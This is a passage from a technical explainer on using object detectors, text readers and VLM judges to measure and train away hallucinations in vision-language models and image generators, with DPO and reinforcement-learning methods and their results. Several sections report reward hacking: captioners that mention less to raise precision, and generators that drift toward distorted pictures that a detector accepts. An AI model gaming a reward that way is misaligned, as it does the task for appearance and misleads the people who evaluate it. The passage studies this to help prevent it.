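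A vote counts a narrow decision the same as a confident one. Ren and colleagues avoid this in SSAV by adding the detector's evidence to the VLM's own scores for "yes" and "no". The gain varied by VLM. On POPE's adversarial questions, accuracy rose from 67.80% to 80.78% for mPLUG-Owl2 and from 64.76% to 77.18% for MiniGPT-4, but by only about three points for LLaVA-1.5. Each VLM needed its own weight for the detector (1 for mPLUG-Owl2, 8 for MiniGPT-4 and 3 for LLaVA-1.5). The method also needs the VLM's raw scores, which commercial services may not provide.

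Another approach uses the detector to find a region and the VLM to judge it. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) does this to avoid relying on a single score threshold. Grounding DINO proposes a box for the named object, and Qwen2-VL-7B then checks the crop for that object. In one image, the detector gave a flag a score of only 0.41, but the VLM correctly confirmed it. The VLM also receives its own description of the full image, which weakens it as a verifier because a flag invented in that description could help confirm a false box.

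*ROVI* (2025) divides the work similarly when it labels training images. Detectors draw the boxes because they do so more precisely than VLMs, and a VLM cross-checks the boxes and labels.

A system can also put the tools' results into the judge's prompt, as UniHD does. The judge can then weigh the results against the rest of the scene, but it can also ignore them. Still, on 117 GenOlympiad questions that required evidence, a VLM agreed with people 68.4% of the time when asked directly and 91.5% of the time after a step that grounded the question in evidence.

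### What each option costs

Tools save memory more reliably than they save time. Elfatairy and colleagues found that their pipeline used 6.3 GiB of graphics memory and took 0.78 seconds per picture. Qwen3-VL-32B used 62.8 GiB and took 0.99 seconds, while Qwen3-VL-8B used 16.8 GiB and took 0.49 seconds.

A judge takes longer the more questions it is asked, while the pipeline runs its detector once per picture. Qwen3-VL-8B takes about 0.105 seconds per question, so the pipeline is faster from eight questions, or from four against the 32B version. A long description can easily contain more than eight claims, but there will be many that the pipeline can't check. Asking the judge everything in one question would save time, but it caused the drop in κ from 0.743 to 0.482.

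Using both kinds of checker can take less time than using the VLM alone. In the system by Ma and colleagues, the VLM reads the request once and a small network picks one of the detector's boxes. This took 41% of the time that the VLM needed to write out box coordinates itself, and 23% when several requests about the same image shared one detector pass. UniHD is one of the more expensive systems because it uses a paid commercial VLM, and its tools take additional time to run.

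## How are tool verdicts used to train a vision-language model to hallucinate less?

Correcting responses one at a time delays each one, and the VLM keeps making the same mistakes. Developers can also use the verdicts as training data. The tools then run only before or during training, and the trained VLM answers at its normal speed without them. Developers can also discard training examples, as OVFact does when it ranks captions, whereas a system that checks a particular response has to decide about every claim in it.

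### Preference pairs and DPO

A preference pair is two responses to the same image and request, one of them marked as better by a person, a model judge or a program that runs a detector. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the usual way to train on such pairs. Earlier methods first trained a separate model to predict which response people would prefer, then used its scores as a reward. DPO skips this step and directly changes the VLM's probabilities for the two responses.

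Write x for the image and request, y_w for the better response (the winner) and y_l for the worse one (the loser). Training adjusts one copy of the VLM, whose probabilities are π, and keeps a second copy, π_ref, frozen as it was at the start. The loss for one pair, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

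where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first fraction is how many times likelier the winner has become since the start, and the second is the same for the loser. If R is the first fraction divided by the second, the loss simplifies to

loss = −log[ R^β / (R^β + 1) ]

Before training, R is 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the winner three times as likely as before and the loser a quarter as likely. R is then 12, and with β = 0.5 the loss falls to 0.25.

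The constant β controls how far the VLM moves from the frozen copy. For the term in square brackets to reach 0.9, R has to reach 81 if β is 0.5 and 59,049 if β is 0.2. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its words, so if each response has 20 words, changing each word's probability by a factor of about 1.3 is enough to reach 59,049. The loss depends only on R, so it also falls if the loser becomes less likely while the winner stays as likely as before.

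### How SENTINEL builds its pairs

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, apply DPO to single sentences. They noticed that hallucinated objects become more frequent towards the end of a long description, and that removing them from the second sentence makes the later sentences cleaner too. Their method, SENTINEL, therefore builds its pairs sentence by sentence:

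1. The VLM receives a photograph and a request for a detailed description. It writes several versions of the next sentence and stops each one at the full stop.
2. A scene-graph parser, a small model that turns a sentence into triples, extracts the objects. "A little black cat sits on a chair next to a table" becomes (cat, is, little), (cat, is, black), (cat, sit on, chair) and (chair, next to, table). The program keeps the nouns and uses a dictionary to remove those for feelings, shapes, places and similar things, which leaves cat, chair and table.
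3. Grounding DINO and YOLO-World search for each object. If both find it, it counts as real, and if neither does, it counts as hallucinated. The program ignores objects on which they disagree.
4. A sentence that contains a hallucinated object can become a loser. A sentence whose objects are all real can become a winner.
5. The program pairs a winner with a loser. It prefers winners that mention something from the text so far.
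6. It adds the winner to the text and goes back to step 1, until the description ends.

Suppose the photograph shows the street scene with the bench, and the text so far is "Two men are sitting on a green bench." The VLM writes four versions of the next sentence:

| Candidate sentence | Grounding DINO finds | YOLO-World finds | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog is asleep beside the bench. | Dog, bench | Dog, bench | Winner |
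| A backpack is leaning against the bench. | Bench | Bench | Loser |
| One of the men is holding a phone. | Man, phone | Man | None, because the detectors disagree about the phone |
| A sign hangs above a door. | Sign, door | Sign, door | Possible winner, but unrelated to the text so far |

The first two sentences form the pair. They have the same style and both mention the bench, so the main difference is that one contains a real dog and the other a hallucinated backpack. In the DPO formula, x now includes the photograph, the request and the sentence about the two men. That sentence is the same on both sides and cancels out, so only the words of the two new sentences affect the loss. The text then becomes "Two men are sitting on a green bench. A dog is asleep beside the bench.", and the VLM writes new candidates for the third sentence.

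Peng and colleagues obtained 8,600 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B from about 4,000 Visual Genome photographs, without using any of the dataset's labels.

### Results on Object HalBench and AMBER

In Object HalBench, a VLM describes COCO photographs in detail. The benchmark uses the same two scores as CHAIR, one for responses and one for mentions. A language model picks out the objects in the responses, whereas the original CHAIR program uses a list of words.

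AMBER has two parts and its own labels. For descriptions, it gives the same two scores, plus coverage and a "Cog" score:

Cog = mentioned objects that are on a list of likely hallucinations ÷ all mentioned objects

The second part consists of yes/no questions about existence, attributes, relations, states, numbers and actions.

The table compares SENTINEL with two other methods that use DPO. In HA-DPO, GPT-4 finds and corrects the hallucinations, then rewrites the original and corrected responses in its own style. RLAIF-V splits each response into smaller statements, has an open-weight model score each one and combines the scores. The first three columns give hallucination rates, so lower is better. TextVQA measures how well a model answers questions about text in images, as a check that training hasn't damaged other abilities. All figures are percentages.

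| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench, responses | Object HalBench, mentions | AMBER, responses | TextVQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 28.0 | 35.5 | 58.2 |
| HA-DPO | 37.0 | 20.9 | 30.9 | 56.7 |
| RLAIF-V | 7.8 | 4.2 | 15.7 | 55.1 |
| SENTINEL | 4.3 | 2.6 | 14.6 | 58.2 |

SENTINEL does better than RLAIF-V on Object HalBench, but the two are about level on AMBER, where 2.9% of SENTINEL's mentions are hallucinated and 2.8% of RLAIF-V's. They differ more clearly on other benchmarks. RLAIF-V lost three points on TextVQA, and its accuracy on HallusionBench, a set of hard questions about images and illusions, fell from 46.9% to 35.4%, while SENTINEL reached 47.6%.

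This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using detectors instead of a judge, because RLAIF-V also differs in comparing whole responses and training for four rounds. When Peng and colleagues used SENTINEL's detectors to build pairs of whole captions, 10.1% of responses contained hallucinations, more than with RLAIF-V. Working sentence by sentence therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice of verifier. The VLM being trained would be a poor judge of its own output, though. In *CLOSE* (2026), when a VLM was asked a separate question about each object it had hallucinated, it still answered "yes" 38% to 56% of the time.

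Pairs marked by people reduce hallucinations more per pair than those marked by detectors. RLHF-V, which uses human corrections, brought the share of responses with hallucinations down to 12.2% with 1,400 pairs, while SENTINEL, which uses detectors, reached 39.0% with 2,000. However, detectors can produce more pairs with little extra effort.

The method also works on VLMs that hallucinate less to begin with. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's share of responses with hallucinations on Object HalBench fell from 15.0% to 4.7%, and its TextVQA accuracy stayed at 77.7%.

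### Which parts of SENTINEL matter

Peng and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time and measured the share of Object HalBench responses with hallucinations:

| Version | Responses with hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Full method | 4.3% |
| GPT-4 rewrites both sentences | 4.8% |
| Objects on which the detectors disagree count as hallucinated | 8.3% |
| Objects on which the detectors disagree count as real | 10.3% |
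| The program adds a hallucinated sentence to the text instead of a clean one | 14.3% |

Rewriting the sentences with GPT-4 makes hallucination only slightly worse, but it removes most of the gain in general ability. On MM-Vet, a test of varied questions about images, the score rose from 31.1 to 32.6 with the original sentences and only to 31.3 with the rewritten ones. GPT-4 was told to change the style and keep the content. The VLM would rarely produce the rewritten sentences itself, so part of the training goes into wording it would not have used. Peng and colleagues also suspect that rewriting blurs the difference between the real and the hallucinated sentence.

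The last row shows how much the text before a sentence matters. If that text already contains an invented object, the VLM trains on descriptions that have gone wrong and learns less about avoiding the first mistake.

A separate comparison tested the detectors. Hallucinations appeared in 14.3% of responses with Grounding DINO alone, 12.3% with YOLO-World alone and 6.6% with both. OmDet alone did worst, at 19.3%, because it often found objects that weren't there. The full method's rate was 4.3%, lower than the pair's, so the detector figures are best compared only with each other.

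Peng and colleagues also tried using a detector without training the VLM. The VLM wrote five candidates for each sentence, and a program kept one for which Grounding DINO found every mentioned object in the image. This reduced the share of responses with hallucinations only from 52.7% to 33.5%, and it slowed the VLM, mainly because it had to write five sentences for each one kept.

### Choosing between whole answers

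A simpler method compares complete answers instead of sentences. Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, start from a large collection of questions about images and have the VLM write two new answers to each. DETR, a detector for the 80 COCO categories, lists the objects in the image. The answer with the lower CHAIRᵢ, measured against that list, becomes the preferred one. Dropping pairs with equal scores removed nearly 90% of the data and left 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

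| β | AMBER, responses with hallucinations | AMBER, coverage | Object HalBench, responses with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.0% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
| 0.5 | 18.4% | 48.7% | 20.1% |
| 0.3 | 16.2% | 47.4% | 13.1% |
| 0.2 | 14.7% | 46.6% | 8.6% |

As β gets smaller and the VLM moves further from its starting point, hallucinations fall, but so does coverage. The untrained VLM's 47.4% on Object HalBench differs from the 52.7% that Peng and colleagues measured, so small differences between the two methods on that benchmark mean little.

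Coverage falls because of how the program picks winners. An answer that names one real object has a CHAIRᵢ of 0, so it beats an answer that names nine real objects and one invented one, which has a CHAIRᵢ of 0.1. Dropping ties lowers coverage slightly further, from 48.4% to 46.6% at β = 0.2.

SENTINEL may have a similar effect, but Peng and colleagues do not report its coverage. GPT-4o-mini rated the trained VLM's descriptions as slightly more detailed than the untrained VLM's (8.32 against 8.21 out of 10), but it judged only the text. In one of their examples, the trained VLM left the shower out of its description of a bathroom, while both the untrained VLM and GPT-4V included it.

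### Scores as rewards

Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed pairs with a reward. The VLM writes a response, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because the program scores responses from the latest version of the VLM, training addresses its current mistakes instead of those it made when the pairs were collected. Developers also train image generators this way, with a tool that checks the picture instead of the text.

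Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, first used CHAIR directly, rewarding each caption for its precision (1 − CHAIRᵢ). They then tried the Object Consistency Score (OCS), which combines precision and recall by the same formula as OVFact's F1. Recall here is the share of the image's objects that the caption mentions.

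The table shows the results for InstructBLIP, an older VLM. All figures are percentages.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | CHAIRₛ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9 | 71.3 | 60.9 |
| 1 − CHAIRᵢ | 93.7 | 20.6 | 14.4 |
| OCS | 93.2 | 70.2 | 17.8 |

With precision as the only reward, the VLM learned to mention very little. This is reward hacking, and the method would have looked best if CHAIR had been the only test. With OCS as the reward, precision was almost as high and recall hardly fell. Captions still became shorter, at 81 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 110.

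The full reward also subtracts a penalty, λ · KL, where KL measures how far the VLM's word probabilities have drifted from those of the original VLM. Without this penalty, captions could turn into bare lists of objects. Training changed only a short learned prompt and a small component that predicts the reward, which together are less than 0.01% of the VLM's size. Nguyen and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

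### Fewer claims instead of better ones

In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same shortcut in a newer VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the VLM writes several responses to each image and training favours those that score above the group's average. In the test with detailed descriptions, the VLM stated 41.6 separate facts per response before this training, 31.7 after GRPO and 24.3 after a variant called DAPO. The remaining facts were more often right, so hallucination rates alone would not have shown this drop.

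Rewarding Qwen2.5-VL's whole responses for both precision and coverage raised coverage, but hallucinations also rose, to as much as 17% of mentioned objects. OCS, a score of the same form, succeeded with InstructBLIP, and the models' starting points may explain the difference. A score of this kind rises fastest when its lower part improves, and one point of coverage is worth (precision/coverage)² points of precision. InstructBLIP began with nearly equal precision and coverage, so a point of each was worth about the same. Qwen2.5-VL began with a precision of about 88% and a coverage of about 50%, so a point of coverage was worth about three points of precision. The quickest way to raise its score was to mention more objects, including doubtful ones.

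Long and colleagues propose adding more labels and assigning credit in smaller units. COCO labels cover only some of the objects that a VLM mentions, so many true claims receive no credit. To add labels, Long and colleagues collected the object names that Qwen2.5-VL used most often in its descriptions and reduced them to 160 objects, with 894 synonyms and word forms. A model judge, Qwen3.6-27B, then labeled each object as present or absent in each of 5,000 COCO photographs, answering one question per photograph and object. With this dataset, called DOPA, a program could score an average of 5.1 objects per response, compared with 2.7 under the COCO labels.

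The second change is to give credit to each part of a sentence separately. The method, SCAPO, assigns each part one of four rewards:

- −1 if it mentions an object that is absent.
- +1 if it mentions only real objects and at least one of them is new in the response.
- 0 if it only repeats real objects.
- −0.1 if it contains no object on the list.

In the sentence "A dog is asleep beside the bench, a red umbrella lies on the ground, and the dog looks peaceful", the umbrella is invented, and the three parts earn +1, −1 and 0. If the program scored the whole response at once, it would also penalize the words about the dog, and the VLM's safest strategy would be to write less. Parts that mention no objects get a small penalty, which discourages filler such as "creating a calm atmosphere".

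On the DOPA objects, SCAPO raised Qwen2.5-VL's coverage from 50.5% to 69.6% and lowered its share of hallucinated mentions from 11.8% to 9.4%. On AMBER, coverage rose from 64.0% to 73.2%, but hallucinations stayed almost the same (4.9% and 4.8%). Most of the improvement is therefore in how much the VLM describes. The VLM's accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions rose from 83.9% to 87.4%, but 3.0 of these 3.5 points came from having it describe the image before answering, which needs no training.

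DPO did not produce the shortcut in this comparison. Training on pairs that Qwen3.6-27B had labelled slightly raised the combined score for precision and coverage on all three sets of labels, but it lowered accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions from 83.9% to 71.8%.

### What a VLM learns from a verifier's mistakes

Each losing response in SENTINEL mentions an object that both detectors failed to find. How often that object is actually absent depends on how much the VLM hallucinates. With the error rates assumed earlier for two independent detectors, about 93% of such objects would be absent for the untrained LLaVA-1.5, which hallucinates 28% of the objects it mentions. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which hallucinates 9.2%, the share would be 79%. After training, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinates only 2.6% of the objects it mentions, and about half of those that both detectors reject would be absent.

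Compagnoni and colleagues point out that a developer can build new pairs with the trained VLM and train it again. Repeating the procedure calls for caution because each round would teach the VLM less about hallucination and more about the objects that detectors miss.

The winners contain far fewer errors, because an absent object gets into a winner only if both detectors accept it. Under the same assumptions, about 1 in 200 objects in LLaVA-1.5's winners would be absent from the image. A true sentence that mentions a small ball at the far end of the street can become a loser, and the ball can appear in a winner only if both detectors find it. The mistakes therefore mostly teach the VLM to leave out real objects that detectors tend to miss, such as small, half-hidden or oddly named ones.

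The same thing happens with a reward. Suppose a photograph shows a dog, a bench and a small ball, and the detector misses the ball:

| Caption mentions | OCS with correct labels | OCS with the detector's list |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, bench, ball | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Dog, bench | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The detector's mistake swaps the two scores, so the less complete caption gets the higher one. When the detector reports an object that isn't there, the VLM instead gets a higher score for mentioning it.

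Nguyen and colleagues tested how much a detector's errors matter by replacing the COCO labels with the output of YOLOv8 or YOLO11, which both detect the 80 COCO categories. They kept only detections with a score above 0.7, a high threshold that must have left out many real objects. CHAIRₛ was 25.5% with YOLOv8 and 22.3% with the slightly more accurate YOLO11, compared with 17.8% with the true labels and 59.1% without training. Even an imperfect detector therefore removed most hallucinations. However, they don't report recall for these runs, which would show the effect of the missed objects.

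A careful model judge doesn't avoid the problem either. For DOPA, Long and colleagues told the judge to answer "unsupported" whenever it was unsure, so a real object that is hard to make out counts as absent, and the VLM loses a full point for mentioning it. They checked 30 random photographs for each object and improved the instructions until a new sample contained no errors. But nearly half of the 160 objects appear in fewer than 2% of the photographs. If the 30 photographs were drawn uniformly from the whole set, a judge that missed every instance of an object present in 2% of the set would still pass the check more than half the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55).

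If "stepladder" is not among DOPA's 160 object names, a part of a sentence that mentions only a stepladder earns −0.1 whether or not the image contains one. The reward therefore encourages the VLM to use names on the list, but not to be truthful about other objects.

Scores that count only objects also miss other errors. A caption from Nguyen and colleagues' trained model describes zebras "standing on top of each other", and the score doesn't penalize this because the image does contain zebras. Errors that remain after training may also be harder for readers to notice. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) warns of this for reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, giving the example of a VLM that calls a boat "wooden" when a person can hardly tell the material from the picture.

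### Tests that use the same objects

If training and testing use the same list of objects, the test can't show whether the model also hallucinates other objects less. Compagnoni and colleagues choose winners with COCO's 80 categories and the synonyms from the CHAIR program, then test with CHAIR on COCO photographs, so neither step counts invented objects outside that list. On Object HalBench, which also uses COCO photographs, the share of responses with hallucinations fell by 82% of its original value, but on AMBER it fell by 58%. For SENTINEL, the corresponding figures are 92% and 59%. The AMBER results are still good, but the COCO tests overstate the improvement.

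Long and colleagues measured this effect on coverage by training the same VLM twice with SCAPO, once with COCO's labels and once with DOPA's:

| Training labels | Coverage of COCO's objects | Coverage of DOPA's objects | Coverage on AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 50.5% | 64.0% |
| COCO | 78.8% | 52.0% | 66.1% |
| DOPA | 73.7% | 69.6% | 73.2% |

Training with COCO's labels added 14.5 points on COCO's objects and only about two on the other lists. The VLM had mostly learned to name the things that the reward covered. Each set of labels looks best when the test uses the same labels, so the AMBER column is the fairest comparison.

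Familiar photographs also make a VLM look more reliable. *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) compared COCO with Objects365, a 365-category dataset that most VLMs have not trained on. In short captions, a VLM built on Llama 3 hallucinated 3.8% of the objects it mentioned on COCO photographs and 14.5% on Objects365. Its accuracy on adversarial yes/no questions in the style of POPE was 75.8% on COCO. Switching to Objects365 photographs lowered its accuracy to 65.6% on questions about the COCO categories, and asking about the other 285 categories lowered it further to 58.2%.

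### Learning to draw boxes is not enough

The main question of the 2024 study was whether VLMs hallucinate less if they learn to locate objects themselves. This seems plausible, since a VLM that can point to a bench should be less likely to describe one that isn't there. Earlier studies had reported this effect, but mostly on yes/no questions and COCO photographs.

The study built VLMs on three language models and trained each with and without two kinds of exercise. In one, the VLM received a description and gave the coordinates of a box, or received the coordinates and gave a description. In the other, it wrote captions with a box after each object. The VLMs did learn to draw boxes. With both exercises, the version built on Vicuna, one of the three language models, placed 74% of boxes correctly on one test. But its share of hallucinated objects on Objects365 was 12.6%, compared with 12.4%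 without the exercises. For the other two language models, the share fell by 0.7 and 2.0 points, and the results on yes/no questions did not improve consistently.

Making the VLM write a box after each object in its captions helped slightly, usually by one or two points on Objects365, but object coverage fell by about three points. One VLM still invented a woman in its caption of a painting and drew a box for her. In another image, it drew a box around a rhinoceros but called it an elephant.

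The training runs were fairly small, so the exercises might help more at a larger scale. The likelier explanation is that the exercises contain only objects that are in the image, so the VLM gets no practice in noticing that an object is absent. SENTINEL's rejected responses and SCAPO's negative rewards provide that practice, as did the false descriptions in VBackChecker's training.

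## What happens when an image generator is trained on a detector's or text reader's score?

A person gives an image generator a prompt such as "a photo of a green bench and a dog", and a verifier checks whether the resulting picture fits the prompt. The tools do the same work as when they check a claim about an image, except that the prompt replaces the claim and any error is in the image. Developers first used the results to compare generators and then, a few years later, to train them.

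### GenEval

The best-known test of this kind is *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023). Its 553 prompts come from templates that use the 80 COCO categories, so a program can be told in advance exactly what to look for.

| Task | Example prompt | What the program requires |
|---|---|---|
| One object | A photo of a bench | A bench |
| Two objects | A photo of a bench and a dog | Both |
| Counting | A photo of three dogs | Exactly three dogs |
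| Colour | A photo of a green bench | A bench that CLIP classifies as green |
| Position | A photo of a dog left of a bench | Both, with the centres of their boxes in the right order |
| Two colours | A photo of a green bench and a brown dog | Both, each in its own colour |

The detector is Mask2Former, trained on COCO, and a box is accepted if its score is above 0.3. For counting, the threshold is 0.9, because the detector tended to return extra low-scoring boxes when a picture contained several objects of the same type. To check a colour, the program cuts out the object, paints everything around it grey and has CLIP compare the crop with "a photo of a green bench", "a photo of a red bench" and so on. The closest match is taken as the colour, so this step needs no threshold. A picture passes only if every check succeeds; otherwise the program reports the reason, such as two dogs instead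 of three.

Ghosh and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,200 images. The 83% agreement mentioned earlier comes from this study, in which two people agreed on 88% of the images. On the 860 images where all five people agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time. It had trouble with clip art, overlapping objects of the same type, and objects with holes, where the colour behind shows through.

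These results are for the images of 2023. A third of the test images were web pictures found by search. The best generator that Ghosh and colleagues tested got 61% of GenEval's prompts right, and none got more than 15% of the position prompts right. A verifier this accurate could tell such generators apart.

### Why the agreement did not last

As Kamath and colleagues found, GenEval has since drifted away from people's judgments. The table shows six of their eight generators, roughly from oldest to newest, with the percentage of images that passed:

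| Generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's errors change how image generators rank. GenEval ranks Gemini below Bagel and Qwen-Image, while people rank it first. Kamath and colleagues add that papers often report gains of 2 to 3 points on GenEval, much less than the gap between GenEval's scores and human judgments for any recent generator.

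The detector's errors come mainly from its training data. The dining table that it mistook for a bench did not look like those in COCO photographs, which are usually seen from above with chairs or people around them. A good generator also makes few bad pictures, so a larger share of the detector's rejections are mistakes. An audit in *EPIC* (2026), a paper on steering an image generator while it works, fits this explanation. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them (83.7%) to be correct. The judge was itself a model, and the audit left out the pictures that GenEval had passed, so it can't show how many bad pictures GenEval accepts.

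GenEval has also become too easy. Once a language model had added detail to the prompts, human raters accepted about 95% or more of the pictures from each of the four newest generators. Kamath and colleagues therefore wrote GenEval 2, which has 800 prompts of 3 to 10 elements, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". The best generator got 85.3% of the elements right but got every element right in only 35.8% of the prompts.

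GenEval 2 replaces the detector with the VLM judge described earlier. The judge's scores rank pictures well but are too high in absolute terms. Gemini's average score for whole prompts was 44.6, but people passed only 31.0% of its pictures.

### The score as a reward

The program that grades a finished generator can also grade pictures during training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, did this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Such a generator starts from random noise and turns it into a picture over a series of small steps. Normally the starting noise fully determines the picture. Flow-GRPO adds a little fresh noise at each step, so that every step has a probability that training can raise or lower. As in the GRPO training of VLMs, a program compares the scores of a group of pictures made for the same prompt, and each picture gets

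advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the steps that led to pictures with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

For counting, the reward is

r = 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref

where N_gen is the number of objects the detector finds and N_ref the number in the prompt. A picture with three dogs instead of four gets 0.75. This partial credit matters at the start of training, when a generator may never produce exactly four dogs and would otherwise get the same zero for every attempt. For position and colour, a picture gets part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the position or colour is also right.

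For text, the prompts ask for a sign with certain words on it, and the reward is based on the edit distance N_e between the requested text and the text on the sign:

r = max(1 − N_e / N_ref, 0)

Here N_ref is the number of characters requested. If the prompt asks for "OPEN", a sign that reads "OPIN" scores 0.75. A sign that reads "OPEN 9–5" scores 0, because the four extra characters count as four errors.

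| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, all tasks | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| GenEval, position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| GenEval, two colours | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.92 |

Some of this improvement extends to objects and counts that weren't used in training. In a separate run, a generator trained on 60 of the object categories improved its score on the other 20 from 0.64 to 0.90. A generator trained on prompts for two to four objects improved its score on prompts for five or six from 0.13 to 0.48.

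The 0.95 is harder to interpret because the same detector produced both the reward and the test score. To reach 95%, a generator has to draw the right objects in a way that a detector trained on COCO recognises, so part of the gain is probably a shift towards pictures that are easy for that detector to recognise.

Liu and colleagues also measured image quality with automatic scores, including DeQA. Training on GenEval's reward lowered the DeQA score from 4.07 to 2.77, but only to 4.01 when the reward included a penalty for drifting away from the original generator, like the one Nguyen and colleagues used for captions. The GenEval score was 0.95 in both cases, so the detector's score did not reflect the much worse pictures from the generator trained without the penalty. Training with the penalty takes longer, and Liu and colleagues say that some prompts still led to reward hacking.

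### What the pictures come to look like

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro on different rewards and compared the pictures. The rewards included scores from Grounding DINO and from ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. Another reward was HPS, a model's prediction of how much people will like a picture.

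| Reward | What the pictures became |
|---|---|
| Grounding DINO or ORM | Simple scenes with the objects in the centre, and less variety and realism |
| HPS | Bright, oversaturated colours and less accurate objects |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Still oversaturated, although training was more stable |

Under all of these rewards, many pictures contained distorted objects, such as impossibly shaped tennis rackets, people with extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues also tested T2I-R1, an earlier recipe that combines these three rewards with a model that answers questions about the picture. They used the question-answering model only as part of this mix, so its separate effect is unknown.

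To find out why the rewards allowed the distortions, they collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair had the same prompt, but only one contained a distorted object. A good reward should score the undistorted picture higher.

| Reward | Clean picture higher | Tie | Distorted picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |

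Grounding DINO gave the clean and distorted pictures the same score in 71% of the pairs. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", it scored both 0.9, while ORM, the fine-tuned VLM, gave the clean picture 0.60 and the distorted one 1.0. ORM was therefore no better than the detector at detecting this kind of error.

The evidence that training made the distortions worse is weaker. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the realism of pictures from a separate set of prompts. After training with Grounding DINO, the rating rose from 0.355 to 0.410 for the small version of Janus-Pro and fell from 0.547 to 0.517 for the larger version. The safer conclusion is that a detector reward does not train a generator to remove distortions and sometimes adds to them.

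### How training finds a detector's mistakes

A detector has to recognise a dog that is blurred, half hidden or seen from an odd angle, so it learns to tolerate unusual shapes. That is useful in photographs, but it also means that the detector accepts a badly drawn dog. When the detector checks a finished description, this causes an occasional false acceptance. In training, false acceptances can multiply. Suppose the prompt is "a photo of a dog in a park":

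1. The generator makes a group of pictures. Most show a normal dog among trees. A few show a large, flat dog that looks pasted onto the scene and has five legs.
2. The detector finds the large dog every time. It misses some of the normal dogs because they are small or partly behind a tree.
3. The pasted dogs therefore have a slightly higher average reward, and training makes them more common.
4. The next group comes from the changed generator and contains more pasted dogs, so the same thing happens again.

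A simplified calculation shows how quickly this can add up. It starts with pasted dogs in 5% of the pictures and a detector that accepts all of these and 90% of the normal ones. Each round multiplies the share of each kind of picture by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. After 10 rounds, 13% of the pictures have a pasted dog, and after 28 rounds, half of them do. Over those 28 rounds the average reward rises from 0.905 to 0.95, so the generator appears to be improving.

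In this example, the false rejections do as much harm as the false acceptances. If the detector also accepted every normal dog, both kinds of picture would earn the same reward, and training would neither favour the pasted dogs nor remove them. An error rate measured before training is also a poor guide to the error rate afterwards. The detector's behaviour on each kind of picture stays the same, but the generator produces more and more of the kind the detector gets wrong. A penalty for drifting away from the original generator slows this shift but does not correct the detector.

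Text readers have a similar weakness. *TextPecker* (2026) argues that they tend to miss malformed letters, so a reward based on them can give full marks to a word with broken or warped strokes. A reader that corrects spelling, as many did with rare words in Zhang's test, could also reward "VEICHLES" on a sign when the prompt asked for "VEHICLES". *TextAlign* (2026) points out that a text reader returns only a string, with no information about the letters' shapes. It replaces the reader with a VLM, Qwen3.5-9B, which is asked, among other things, whether the picture contains any text and whether any letters are correct but badly distorted. However, *TextPecker* found that general VLMs also have trouble detecting such defects.

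### Adding a check for distortions

Hong and colleagues propose an extra reward for pictures without distortions, called ArtifactReward. A VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, receives the picture and is asked whether it contains anything unrealistic. The reward is

R = p(no) / [p(yes) + p(no)]

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities of the two answers. The VLM is not trained for this. Instead, a program improves the wording of the question. It starts with a simple question, collects the pictures on which the VLM was wrong, has a language model suggest better wordings and keeps those that work best. This takes only about 200 labelled pictures.

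ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, although this may slightly overstate its accuracy because the developers tuned the question on a similar small collection. Adding ArtifactReward to the Grounding DINO reward raised the GPT-4o realism rating from 0.410 to 0.555 for the small Janus-Pro and from 0.517 to 0.630 for the larger one. The pictures also matched their prompts slightly better. When the generator had been trained on HPS, ArtifactReward lowered the beauty ratings, probably because the pictures were less colourful.

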